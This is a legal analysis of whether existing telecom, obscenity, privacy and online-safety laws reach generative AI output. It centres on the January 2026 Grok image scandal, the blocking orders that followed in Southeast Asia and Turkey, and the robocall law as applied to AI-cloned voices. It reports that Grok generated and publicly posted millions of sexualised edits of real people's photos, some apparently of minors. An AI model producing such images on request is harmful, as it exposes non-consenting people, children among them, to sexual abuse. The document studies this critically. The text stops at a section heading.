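# How far existing telecom and obscenity law covers generative AI

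## What does it mean to apply an old statute to an AI system's output?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video, called output, in response to a request. The provider is the company or person that offers the service to users, whether or not it trained the underlying model. These systems reached a mass public only around 2022, and most of the statutes that bear on their output are older: obscenity and child protection offences, communications acts from the 1990s, robocall rules, consumer and data protection law, and online safety laws that legislators wrote with social networks in mind. Applying one of these statutes to an output means checking whether the facts fit each of its words. Officials in about ten countries had to do this quickly in January 2026, after users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress women and children in photographs,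 in public view.

### From the model to the screen

Several parties help create an AI-generated picture and deliver it to a viewer. A developer trains the model, a provider builds it into a service, and a user types the request. If someone posts the picture on a social network, the company running the network stores and displays it, and an internet access provider carries it to the viewer. One company may fill several of these roles.

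A statute that puts duties on "the service" may apply to a different company depending on which version of Grok a person uses. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) distinguishes three. X Corp., which runs the social network, provides "Grok on X", a chatbot inside the platform. xAI, which develops Grok, operates the @Grok account, which replies to users in the thread where they address it. xAI also runs a standalone chatbot with its own app and website. Replies from @Grok in a public thread are public by default, while the output of the other two is private unless the user shares a link. The two companies have had the same parent since March 2025. When Grok first produced images, in August 2024, a third party supplied the image model.

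Lawmakers of earlier decades mostly assumed that a person wrote, drew or photographed something and a separate business carried or stored it. The author was responsible for the content, while the telephone company, and later the web host, was responsible only in limited cases. Host immunity, such as Section 230 in the United States, relies on that division, since it shields an online service from liability for what its users post. A chatbot's reply fits the division badly because the user supplies a prompt and perhaps someone else's photograph, the provider's model generates the result, and quite possibly no employee ever sees it.

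Early debate about AI and law centred on what Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, describes as the "substitution effect", such as what should happen to liability when an automated car replaces a human driver. A chatbot on a social network takes over part of the author's work and part of the publisher's, so it does not simply replace one person. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the four steps once needed to make and share a fake nude of a real person: the abuser found a capable tool, obtained a photograph of the target, generated the picture in private, and posted it somewhere else. With @Grok, the tool is built into the platform, the photograph is often there already, and generating the picture also posts it publicly. Older offences, by contrast, tend to treat making and distributing as separate acts, often by separate people.

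### Five elements and one picture

However bad the conduct, a statute applies only if the facts meet all of its conditions, which are called elements. Five kinds of element matter here. The actor is whoever the statute binds, which may be "any person" or only a licensed operator. The act is what the actor does, such as making, possessing, transmitting or publishing. The object is the thing acted on, such as a photograph or obscene material (sexual material that a country's criminal law forbids people to make, sell or distribute). The medium is the channel used, such as a telephone call or a website. The state of mind is the intent or knowledge that the actor must have, though some regulatory duties require none.

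Suppose a woman posts a holiday photograph on a social network. A stranger replies, asking the network's chatbot to remove her clothes, and seconds later the altered picture appears as a public reply. The picture is a synthetic non-consensual intimate image, meaning a nude or sexual image of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. Each kind of statute is hard to apply to this case for a different reason.

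| Kind of statute | Element in doubt | What a court or regulator would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Website-blocking powers | Medium | Does a power over websites cover a chatbot, and can access providers cut it off without cutting off the whole network? |
| Robocall rules | Medium | Nobody placed a call. Would a cloned voice on the telephone be different? |
| Obscenity offences | Actor, object | Who made the picture, and is it sexual enough? |
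| Child protection offences | Object | The woman is an adult. Had she been a child, would an altered photograph count as an image of abuse? |
| Online safety law | Medium, act | Is the reply content from another user, and do duties about sharing reach the making? |
| Host immunity | Actor | Did the user post this, or did the provider? |
| Consumer and data protection law | Act, object | Was offering the tool unfair to anyone, and is a false picture information about her? |
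| Cybercrime codes | Actor, state of mind | The user meant it. What did the company know? |

The companies behind Grok told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, and xAI added that the person who typed the prompt is the one collecting, using or disclosing any personal information. The Commissioner disagreed because the companies built, host and commercially offer the tool. Both positions have some merit, since the user chose the victim and the request, while the company chose how the model would respond to such requests.

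Whether someone creates or shares the output can matter just as much. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that the British statute treats AI output that users share with one another as user content, just as if a person had drawn it. Yet the regulator's investigation of X covered the sharing of pictures made with Grok but not the use of Grok to create them, because the relevant offence was not yet in force.

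Some offences require intention or knowledge, which raises the question of whether a chatbot can intend anything. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that present AI systems do not have intentions as people do, and that where liability depends on intention, this might shield the use of such systems from liability. They would rely instead on objective standards, such as reasonable care. In a shorter version for an Oxford law blog, they add that the programs are not the responsible actors in any case. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, instead list factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular doctrine, without making the system a legal person. These are proposals about what the law should be. Under an existing offence that requires knowledge, a prosecutor still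 has to prove that a human being had that knowledge, or that a company did, by whatever route local law allows.

### Reading words and stretching them

Some old statutes are easier to apply to new technology because they are technology-neutral, meaning they describe conduct or harm without naming a particular technology. Section 233 of Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, for example, forbids the misuse of network or application services to transmit obscene, indecent or grossly offensive content, regardless of how the sender came by it. Canada's private-sector privacy act, PIPEDA, defines personal information as "information about an identifiable individual", and the Privacy Commissioner readily applied this definition to a sexualised deepfake. The Commissioner held that the image, though false, qualified because it appeared to be about a specific person.

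A statute with technology-neutral wording can still rest on the assumption that a human sends the message. The Malaysian wording easily covers an AI-made picture, but it does not specify whether the sender is the user who asked for it, the company whose account posted it, or both.

When a statute's words do not plainly fit a case, a court can read the statute by its purpose or extend it by analogy. Reading by purpose means choosing, from the meanings the words can bear, the one that serves the legislature's aim. Extending by analogy means applying the rule to a case outside its words because the case is relevantly similar. Suppose it is an offence to distribute an intimate photograph of a person without consent. A judge who holds that "photograph" includes a synthetic picture that looks exactly like one is reading by purpose, since the offence exists to protect people from exposure. A judge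 who convicts a man for making such a picture and keeping it on his own computer is extending by analogy, because the man distributed nothing, though what he did may have been just as wrong. The border between the two methods is not sharp, and lawyers on opposite sides of a case will describe the same step differently.

The difference matters most in criminal law because of fair notice, the principle that the state may punish people only for conduct the law had clearly forbidden when they acted. Under Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, courts may not extend an offence by analogy to the disadvantage of the accused. American courts reach a similar result by resolving real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour and by striking down statutes too vague to follow. Fair notice limited prosecutions in Britain in January 2026. Parliament had already passed an offence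 of creating a non-consensual intimate image, and once the scandal broke, ministers promised to bring it into force immediately. Prosecutors still could not use it against anyone who had made such an image of an adult before it took effect.

Regulators have more room to apply an old statute to AI output because they can warn a company before penalising it. A regulator can tell the company how it reads the statute, order it to change the service, and penalise only what the company does afterwards. This argument weakens as penalties grow. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its global revenue, and a company facing that has a decent claim to know the rules beforehand.

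### Grok on X, December 2025 to January 2026

According to the Privacy Commissioner's timeline, the @Grok account could generate images from March 2025 and edit them about a month later, and in July a new model, Grok Imagine, was better at preserving the face in the original photograph. On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The companies say they learned of the sexual images and began investigating on 28 December. That day the @Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two girls, aged perhaps 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing. Hendrix (2026), in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, notes that a user had prompted the chatbot to write the apology, so it was not quite a corporate statement.

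The number of images Grok posted rose sharply after 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then to 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before. On 2 January Reuters journalists watched public requests for ten minutes and counted 102 attempts to put people into bikinis, according to the German broadcaster DW. Most of the people in the pictures had not asked for them. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts mentioning @Grok from 25 December to 1 January. About 95 per cent were replies, nearly all to someone else's post.

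Estimates of how many of the images were sexual vary. Conger and colleagues, writing for the *New York Times*, used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images from the first week of January, and checked a selection by hand. Their deliberately cautious estimate was 41 per cent, or 1.8 million images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images posted between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classed 65 per cent of the sample as sexualised, which implies about three million such images of men, women and children overall. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh followed the account for 24 hours and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands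 of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The newsletter Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gives 6,700 as the total for the day, which must be a slip, since the two larger studies imply well over 6,000 an hour.

The Center's best-known figure, 23,338 sexualised images of people who looked under 18, is extrapolated from 101 such images in its sample of 20,000. Reviewers checked by hand that each person was clearly a minor. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The figure does not measure child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the legal sense, because the Center counted a photorealistic person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised and did not look at the prompts, the original photographs or consent. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, nevertheless writes of "at least"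 23,000 CSAM images, which presents the estimate as a minimum and all the images as illegal. Australia's online safety regulator said on 7 January that the child-related examples it had reviewed so far fell short of the country's legal threshold for CSAM, as Lhomedet reported for Reuters. Bouchaud's team found 30 images of young girls or women in minimal attire in its own non-random set of 20,000, a lower rate than the Center's.

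The episode was still large, but a large share of the pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear rather than naked, and statutes differ on whether such a picture is "intimate", "indecent" or "obscene". The later study by Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower test, counting only conversations in which a user requested a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok supplied it. They found that about 3 per cent of some 50,000 image conversations from February and March 2026, after X had tightened the tool, met this test. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals.

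Officials began to respond on 2 January, when French ministers reported the content to prosecutors as "manifestly illegal" and asked the media regulator to check it against the EU's Digital Services Act, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces scrutiny over sexualized images* (2026). India's IT ministry sent X a notice on 2 or 3 January (accounts differ). *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) records that the ministry accused X of neglecting the due diligence that an Act of 2000 and rules of 2021 require of online intermediaries. Malaysia's communications regulator wrote to X on 3 January and to xAI on 8 January, according to *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026). It also announced investigations of individual X users under section 233. Ofcom demanded an explanation on 5 January and opened a formal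 investigation a week later. The European Commission told X on 8 January to keep its internal documents on Grok, and later opened an investigation too. Indonesia restricted access to the chatbot on 10 January and Malaysia did so on 11 January.

Within ten days, different governments had targeted the content, the platform, the developer and the users writing the prompts, and some had targeted more than one of these. Members of the same government did not always agree. On 8 January Ireland's communications minister, Patrick O'Donovan, said that users, not X, were responsible for the images. The *Irish Examiner* described this as a break with his colleagues.

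## Can a telecom regulator block an AI service under powers written for websites?

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026 by ordering internet access providers to stop users in their countries from reaching it. Governments had long used such blocking orders against pornography and gambling sites. None of the three countries had a general AI statute. Each relied on an older rule that officials considered broad enough, but identifying the rule takes some work because officials tended to name a statute without naming a section.

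### How a block works

Before a phone can open grok.com, it has to look up the site's numerical address on a name server, which the user's access provider usually runs. The provider can set that server to return nothing, or to return the address of a warning page. It can also discard all traffic to the numerical address, but this may block unrelated sites that share the address. In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of freedom of expression after Russia blocked a man's website because another site at the same address was on a drugs blacklist. Open Net Korea (2024), a digital rights group, recounts the case in a legal analysis of Indonesian blocking. Neither method can block a single page or post. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a provider can usually tell which domain a customer is visiting but not what the customer is viewing there.

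A blocking order is legally attractive because it binds the access provider, whose role in carrying the traffic nobody disputes. The official issuing the order does not have to decide whether the user, xAI or X Corp. made a picture, or what any of them knew. The official needs only some ground for thinking that people can get unlawful material through the service, so the order can be valid even if the companies are right that users bear the main responsibility. The order can also take effect when the company running the service is abroad and ignores letters, because the access providers are local and hold local licences.

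### Indonesia

Indonesia's communications ministry relied on Article 9 of the Regulation of the Minister of Communication and Informatics Number 5 of 2020 (MR5), according to Ashri's report for the newspaper *Kompas*, *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm ”Deepfake” di Indonesia* (2026). MR5 covers private operators of "electronic systems", including foreign operators whose systems people use in Indonesia. Its definition of these systems includes devices and procedures that prepare, process, store, display or transmit information. The list doesn't include "create" or "generate", but "prepare" and "process" describe an image generator well enough.

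Under Article 9, an operator must ensure that its system does not contain prohibited information or facilitate its spread. It is doubtful that a model "contains" a picture nobody has yet requested, so Grok is probably covered by the duty not to facilitate. Prohibited information includes anything that breaks Indonesian law, and pornography does so under a 2008 Act. Ang notes that the authorities have used this Act against Indonesian and foreign creators on the subscription site OnlyFans. The ministry's complaint about Grok concerned missing safeguards more than particular pictures. It preliminarily found that Grok had no effective means of stopping users from making pornography out of real photographs of Indonesians, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan 2026).

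The penalty for breaching Article 9 is a block, which only the minister can instruct access providers to impose. MR5 has a more careful procedure for individual items. A ministry or the police must submit a legal analysis, a screenshot and a specific link, and the operator then has 24 hours to remove the item, or four hours in urgent cases such as child pornography. This procedure suits web pages but does little about a generator, because a picture that no one has requested yet has no link. Article 9 allowed the ministry to act against the system as a whole.

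The ministry had criticised Grok in public before the block, but it formally summoned X as part of the same action as the block, according to the state news agency ANTARA. X therefore seems to have had no formal opportunity to explain itself beforehand. The rights group ARTICLE 19 (2021) had warned that MR5 lacked an adequate complaints mechanism and clear limits on cutting off access. An operator can apply to the minister to restore access or go to the administrative court in Jakarta, but by then its service is already offline. In a 2022 case in that court, Open Net Korea, EFF and Access Now argued in a friend-of-the-court brief, *Pernyataan Para Sahabat Pengadilan (Amici Curiae)*, that MR5's registration duty violates human rights.

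### Malaysia

The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) gave more warning. In notices of 3 and 8 January, it demanded technical safeguards and effective moderation to keep Grok from producing content that might break Malaysian law, including section 233 of the 1998 Act. X's replies of 7 and 9 January dealt mainly with how users could report bad content, according to the national news agency Bernama, and the MCMC objected that this did nothing about risks from the tool's design and operation. The objection is fair, because users can report an altered photograph only after it is published, and by then the woman in it has already been exposed.

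The restriction followed on 11 January. Communications Minister Fahmi Fadzil told reporters that he had ordered it himself after receiving the MCMC's report, and that legal action was under consideration (Bernama, 2026).

Section 233 creates a criminal offence but gives no power to block anything. The likelier source of that power is section 263 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which has long required licensees, including access providers, to use their best endeavours to prevent their networks from being used to commit crimes. They must also help prevent offences "under any written law of Malaysia" if the MCMC asks in writing. The MCMC had already reminded access providers of section 263 in a statement about online harm, reported in The Star's *MCMC urges Internet service providers to comply* (2023).

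Together, sections 233 and 263 are well suited to blocking an AI service. Section 263 applies no matter who commits the offence, so the MCMC could act without deciding whether the user, X Corp. or xAI had breached section 233. Section 263 requires no conviction, no hearing for the blocked site and no end date. The Act also protects access providers that follow the MCMC's instructions in good faith, so they have little reason to contest them.

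Malaysia also had the Online Safety Act 2025, which sets out a more explicit blocking process. After a user's report, if the MCMC reasonably concludes that content is harmful, it must order a licensed service to remove it. If the content is on an unlicensed service, the MCMC instead orders access providers to restrict "the relevant parts" of their networks. The Act creates an appeal tribunal and provides for judicial review. Licensees can also make submissions before the MCMC issues a compliance direction, but a foreign provider without a Malaysian licence does not have that right. Like MR5's procedure for single items, the blocking power covers content that somebody has already found and reported. The older and vaguer duty to help prevent offences suits a generative tool better, because the tool's worst output does not exist yet.

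### The Philippines

The Philippine order had the weakest legal basis of the three. On 16 January Henry Aguda, secretary of the Department of Information and Communications Technology, asked the National Telecommunications Commission to block Grok within 24 hours, and the commission did so. The request invoked the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026). Aguda also cited the Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009, according to Delumen's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content* (2026). Neither article cites a section that authorises a block.

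Section 19 of the 2012 Cybercrime Act allowed the justice department to block computer data that appeared to break the Act, without a judge's approval. The Philippine Supreme Court struck the section down in 2014 in *Disini v. Secretary of Justice*. That ruling makes the Act an awkward legal basis for a block ordered without a judge. It does not settle the Grok case, however, because that order came from a different agency with its own authority over telecom companies. *PH's AI ban* (2026), an opinion column in the Manila Standard, accused the government of "Constitutional neglect".

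Aguda's department requested the block through one of its attached agencies, and another carried it out. OONI's *iMAP State of Internet Censorship Report 2022* (2022), from a project that measures internet blocking, lists both the telecommunications commission and the government's cybercrime centre as attached to the department.

Aguda gave two justifications that are hard to reconcile. He told one audience that several laws had been violated because people were using Grok for child pornography, but on another occasion he described the block as prevention, in line with the president's wish to act ahead of potential harm. The department acknowledged that it had no recorded local cases. Cybercrime offences normally concern acts that someone has committed or attempted, but officials used them here to justify a precaution. According to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, officials went ahead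 with the block even though X had promised worldwide restrictions on undressing real people only hours before the announcement.

### The price of coming back

Filipinos regained access on 21 January, after five days, and Malaysians on 23 January, after twelve. Indonesia began restoring access on 1 February, about three weeks after its block. All three governments described the restored access as conditional.

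xAI approached the Philippine cybercrime centre itself and made the broadest promise. It would modify Grok for the Philippines by leaving out the image manipulation that allowed deepfakes and by excluding pornographic content altogether, according to NTD's *Philippines to End Ban on X’s AI Chatbot Grok* (2026). X's worldwide undertaking was much narrower, since it concerned edits that put real people into revealing clothing. Under the Philippine promise Grok would have to refuse a nude drawing of an invented adult, a picture with no victim. Officials lifted the ban after what Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) calls an inter-agency technical assessment, which can have taken a few days at most.

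In Malaysia, the ministry and the MCMC met X's representatives on 21 January to discuss Grok's operation and compliance with Malaysian law (Wong 2026, *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures*). The MCMC then lifted the restriction based on X's "clarifications and initial confirmations", according to the statement quoted in The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform*, and said it would continue monitoring.

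In a written undertaking to Indonesia's minister, X Corp. said it had strengthened technical safeguards, restricted some features, tightened its internal rules and set up an incident response procedure, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. The ministry said it would verify each measure and would block Grok again if it found violations. Continuing checks make more sense here than the proof MR5 requires from an operator seeking restoration. That proof includes a screenshot and a link showing that the system no longer contains prohibited material, but a screenshot can only show that a page has been removed, not what a model will produce when the next person words the request differently.

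It is hard to say how much the blocks achieved. X had limited image generation to paying users on 9 January, before any of the three countries acted. The worldwide restrictions of 14 January came after two of the blocks, but also after Ofcom had opened its investigation. The promise of a modified Grok for the Philippines is the clearest concession to a blocking country. Fontana and colleagues still found sexualised pictures of real people in @Grok conversations in February and March, though their data do not show how Grok behaved in these three countries.

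Blocking a service to extract promises from its owner has a precedent. Open Net Korea describes how a Brazilian court blocked WhatsApp because the company would not hand over data for a drug investigation. The president of Brazil's Supreme Court considered the ban disproportionate because it penalized millions of users for the company's refusal. Open Net Korea argues that Indonesia made the same mistake in 2022 when it blocked sites to make their owners register. The case for blocking Grok is stronger because the service itself was producing the harmful material, whereas the Brazilian court did not object to the content of WhatsApp messages. But the block on Grok also cut off people who used it for harmless tasks, such as translating a letter.

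### What stays reachable

The complaint was about one feature of Grok, image generation and editing. Only the company could turn off that feature and leave the rest of Grok running; access providers could not. Human rights bodies have criticized blocks that cut off so much other material. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey for blocking all Google Sites pages because of one offending site, and again for blocking YouTube. In *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia*, it required authorities to consider whether a less intrusive measure would be enough, and compared blocking a whole website to banning a newspaper. These judgments do not bind the three Southeast Asian countries, but Indonesia has ratified the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights, and the committee that oversees it says restrictions on websites should generally target specific content.

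Defenders of the blocks can point to a 2011 joint declaration in which free-speech experts from the UN and regional bodies accepted that blocking can be justified in exceptional cases, including images of child sexual abuse. Malaysia also asked for safeguards inside the product and waited for replies before blocking it. The same defence is much weaker for the Philippines, where officials had no local cases and had already received a promise of changes.

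The Indonesian block did not work very well at first. At seven in the morning on 12 January, two days after the announcement, *Kompas* tried Grok and got answers both on Grok's website and inside X. Only paying subscribers could freely make and edit images, but X had imposed that restriction, not the ministry. Some users had complained of faulty direct messages and trouble posting comments on X, though nobody established that the block was the cause. Ashri suggests that the access providers had not finished applying the block, and that people were using virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through another country.

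There is also a simpler explanation for Grok inside X. X delivers @Grok's replies the same way as any other post, so an access provider can't block them without blocking X. Indonesia had 25.2 million X accounts in early 2025, the third most of any country. Its minister did not specify which Grok services she meant. But in Malaysia, Fahmi said that the restriction covered Grok and not X, and told Parliament that the MCMC had directed access providers to restrict Grok's website and app, according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026).

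An access provider could block the standalone chatbot, but the public scandal was about the @Grok account, which a provider could not block without blocking all of X. A government needed X's cooperation to stop the account alone. MR5 defines "access blocking" to include closing accounts and deleting content, so the Indonesian minister could perhaps have ordered X to suspend @Grok for Indonesian users. If X had refused, the minister's remaining option would have been to block X.

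Stopping people from using VPNs to get around the block would mean widening the power further. MR5 already prohibits ways of reaching prohibited material, and Human Rights Watch (2021) pointed out that this includes VPNs, which also have many lawful uses. Septiaji Eko Nugroho, head of the Indonesian anti-disinformation group Mafindo, supported the block but also wanted the government to block 19 nudification apps that University of Florida researchers had identified.

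### Why these three countries

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had already restricted platforms over pornography, gambling and illegal sales, so they had legal powers and working routines that they could use against a new kind of harm. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, a commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, makes this a main part of the explanation for their response, along with political incentives and concern for international reputation. She thinks religious conservatism explains less than one might expect, because other conservative societies saw similar harms and did not act as aggressively.

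Indonesia blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the games store Steam in 2022 because their owners had not registered under MR5. Open Net Korea notes that some Indonesians lost access to their wages while PayPal was blocked. In Malaysia, Sinar Project's *Laws cited for internet censorship in Malaysia* reports that officials cited section 233 to block not only pornography but also political blogs, the publishing platform Medium and the investigative news site *Sarawak Report*. The political blocks ended after a change of government.

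Trajano's argument about incentives is harder to test because she does not say what each government stood to gain. Aguda's remark that he was carrying out the president's mandate is consistent with it, but ministers say this about most decisions. Her claim that the measures were not moral regulation seems too strong. Officials emphasized consent and child protection, but the MCMC also objected to "obscene" and "indecent" content, and xAI's promise to Manila covered all pornography. These governments could act so quickly because they already had the machinery for blocking, but moral disapproval may still have been one of their reasons for using it.

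### Turkey and the insults

Turkey had used similar powers against Grok six months earlier, for a different reason. On 9 July 2025, a criminal court in Ankara blocked some of the chatbot's output, about 50 posts by one expert's count, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Prosecutors were investigating alleged insults to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Such offences can carry up to four years in prison, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X's AI chatbot Grok*.

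The Turkish procedure was rather good by the standards that critics apply to MR5, because a judge made the decision and the order covered only particular posts. The order's legal ground, an insult law, is objectionable. The UN committee's guidance on free expression treats heads of state as legitimate targets of criticism, and a judge who applies an insult law faithfully will still suppress political speech.

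As with deepfakes, blocking was convenient here because a court could order it without deciding who was responsible for the post. To convict someone of insulting the president, a prosecutor would need a defendant, and it is far from obvious who that would be when a chatbot composed the insult. The sexual images had identifiable victims and the posts about Erdoğan were political speech, but a blocking order works the same way against both. The limits have to come from the list of grounds for blocking and from whoever checks the decision. Under MR5, one of those grounds is public unrest, and the ministry defines it. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Expresses Concerns About and Calls on Indonesia to Reconsider the ‘MR5’*, from a group that works on free expression and privacy online, argued that a court or another independent authority should define it instead.

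A Turkish court went further in September 2025, ordering a block on Grok's entire X account under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651, which allows restrictions to protect national security and public order. The Freedom of Expression Association, a Turkish group that monitors online censorship, found the order but could not yet identify the court, according to bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*. When bianet published its report, X had not complied and people in Turkey could still open the account.

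## Does a 1991 law on robocalls cover a cloned voice?

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), the main American law against robocalls, covers calls in a cloned voice fairly easily. Like a blocking order, it can apply without anyone deciding whether the content is lawful, because it regulates how callers reach people. A truthful recorded message can violate it, even though a live caller who lies may not. The TCPA therefore applied quickly to AI voices, but it does little about the deception that makes them dangerous.

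### The words of the ban

The ban is in section 227 of title 47 of the U.S. Code, the same title that contains Section 230. It forbids "any person" to call a mobile phone or an emergency line using an automatic dialing system or "an artificial or prerecorded voice", except in emergencies or with the "prior express consent" of the person called. A parallel ban protects home lines from artificial and prerecorded voices. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, can add exemptions, and has done so for a limited number of noncommercial calls to home lines. Consent to advertising calls must be in writing.

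The FCC enforces the law, but states and individual consumers can also sue, with penalties starting at $500 per violation (Pai, 2015, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Ajit Pai*). A company that makes 10,000 unlawful calls risks at least $5 million. The people it called don't have to show that they lost money or that the company meant any harm.

Congress justified the ban by finding that people consider automated calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". That finding does not concern whether the voice sounds real or whose voice it is.

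### The 2024 ruling

The TCPA does not define "artificial" or "prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the FCC issued a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of how an agency reads existing law, that both terms cover current AI voice technology. The ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), explains that AI-generated voice messages are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". If the AI instead communicates through recorded speech, the call uses a prerecorded voice.

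This reading was easy because Congress wrote "artificial or prerecorded". If "artificial" is to add anything to "prerecorded", it must cover speech that no one recorded. Speech synthesizers already existed in 1991, and a cloned voice differs from theirs mainly in being convincing. The FCC therefore didn't need to extend the ban by analogy, and its reading also fit the statute's purpose. A caller would also struggle to argue that the ruling came as a surprise. In 2023, a federal appeals court had remarked in *Trim v. Reward Zone* that an artificial voice could include one "originated by artificial intelligence". Twenty-six state attorneys general supported the FCC's reading, and no commenter opposed it.

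The FCC's headline for the decision, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", overstates it. The law firm Wiley's client note, *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), points out that AI-voice calls remain legal under the same restrictions as other artificial or prerecorded calls. The main restriction is that callers need consent.

### The New Hampshire calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote" for November. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the calls. Kramer wrote a script around the word "malarkey", a Biden favorite, and gave it to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew AI tools. The magician made the audio with Eleven Labs software,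 and Kramer's father paid him $150. A firm called Voice Broadcasting then placed 9,581 calls.

Kramer also told Voice Broadcasting to display the mobile number of a former state Democratic chair as the caller ID. The former chair, whom the order does not name, was running a campaign to get voters to write in Biden and did not know that Kramer was using the number. Kramer had found it in a public campaign finance filing, and told investigators that people are more likely to answer a local call.

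The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for the false caller ID, not the cloned voice. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 forbids causing false caller information to appear with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. A violation does not depend on what the caller says. The FCC noted that a cloned voice may help to prove intent, but Kramer could have received the same fine if a human impressionist had recorded the message. According to CyberScoop, officials calculated the fine by charging $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls, then doubling the total because the conduct was so bad. Kramer did not contest the proposed fine, and one commissioner dissented.

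The FCC pursued Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls onto the network, under a different caller ID rule. American carriers must use STIR/SHAKEN, a system in which the originating carrier gives each call one of three ratings showing how far it has verified the caller's number. Lingo gave these calls the highest rating, which made other carriers less likely to detect them, according to the FCC (2024). The FCC proposed a $2 million fine and settled in August 2024 for $1 million and a compliance plan. Telecompetitor's *FCC Settles Robocall Case for $1M* (2024) reports that the plan includes "Know Your Customer" checks.

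According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024), the FCC did not accuse either Kramer or Lingo of breaking the TCPA. The declaratory ruling came 18 days after the calls, but the FCC did not need it to apply the TCPA, because Kramer's message was a recording and so used a "prerecorded voice" regardless of how it was made. The New Hampshire calls show why regulators worried about cloned voices, but the case never tested the FCC's reading of "artificial".

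New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025, although he admitted arranging the calls (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Juries give no reasons, but the state had to prove elements that are irrelevant under the caller ID rules, such as the impersonation of a candidate. The script never gave Biden's name, and his supporters were running a write-in campaign because he was not on the ballot. The FCC had to show only a false number and a bad intention, and Kramer had described choosing the number in a recorded interview.

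In a civil suit by the League of Women Voters, a voting rights group, Voice Broadcasting and its sister company Life Corporation acknowledged in a consent judgment that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters".

### Courts may now disagree with the FCC

The FCC's ruling would once have bound most federal trial courts. The Hobbs Act requires a party who wants to overturn an FCC order to go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Seven appeals courts had concluded that trial judges therefore had to follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2025).

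The Supreme Court rejected that view by six votes to three on 20 June 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about advertising faxes. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation* page, trial judges in TCPA lawsuits must now decide what the statute means and give the FCC's interpretation only "appropriate respect". A company sued over AI calls can therefore argue that the FCC misread "artificial", even if it never challenged the ruling. But a judge may also read the statute more strictly than the FCC does, which puts companies that carefully follow the FCC's guidance at risk.

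I would not expect the central point to change.

The words "artificial voice" fit AI speech even without the FCC's interpretation. The *Trim* court had already read them that way, though only in passing and in a case about text messages. The FCC's broader statements are easier to dispute.

### Agents, consent, texts and files

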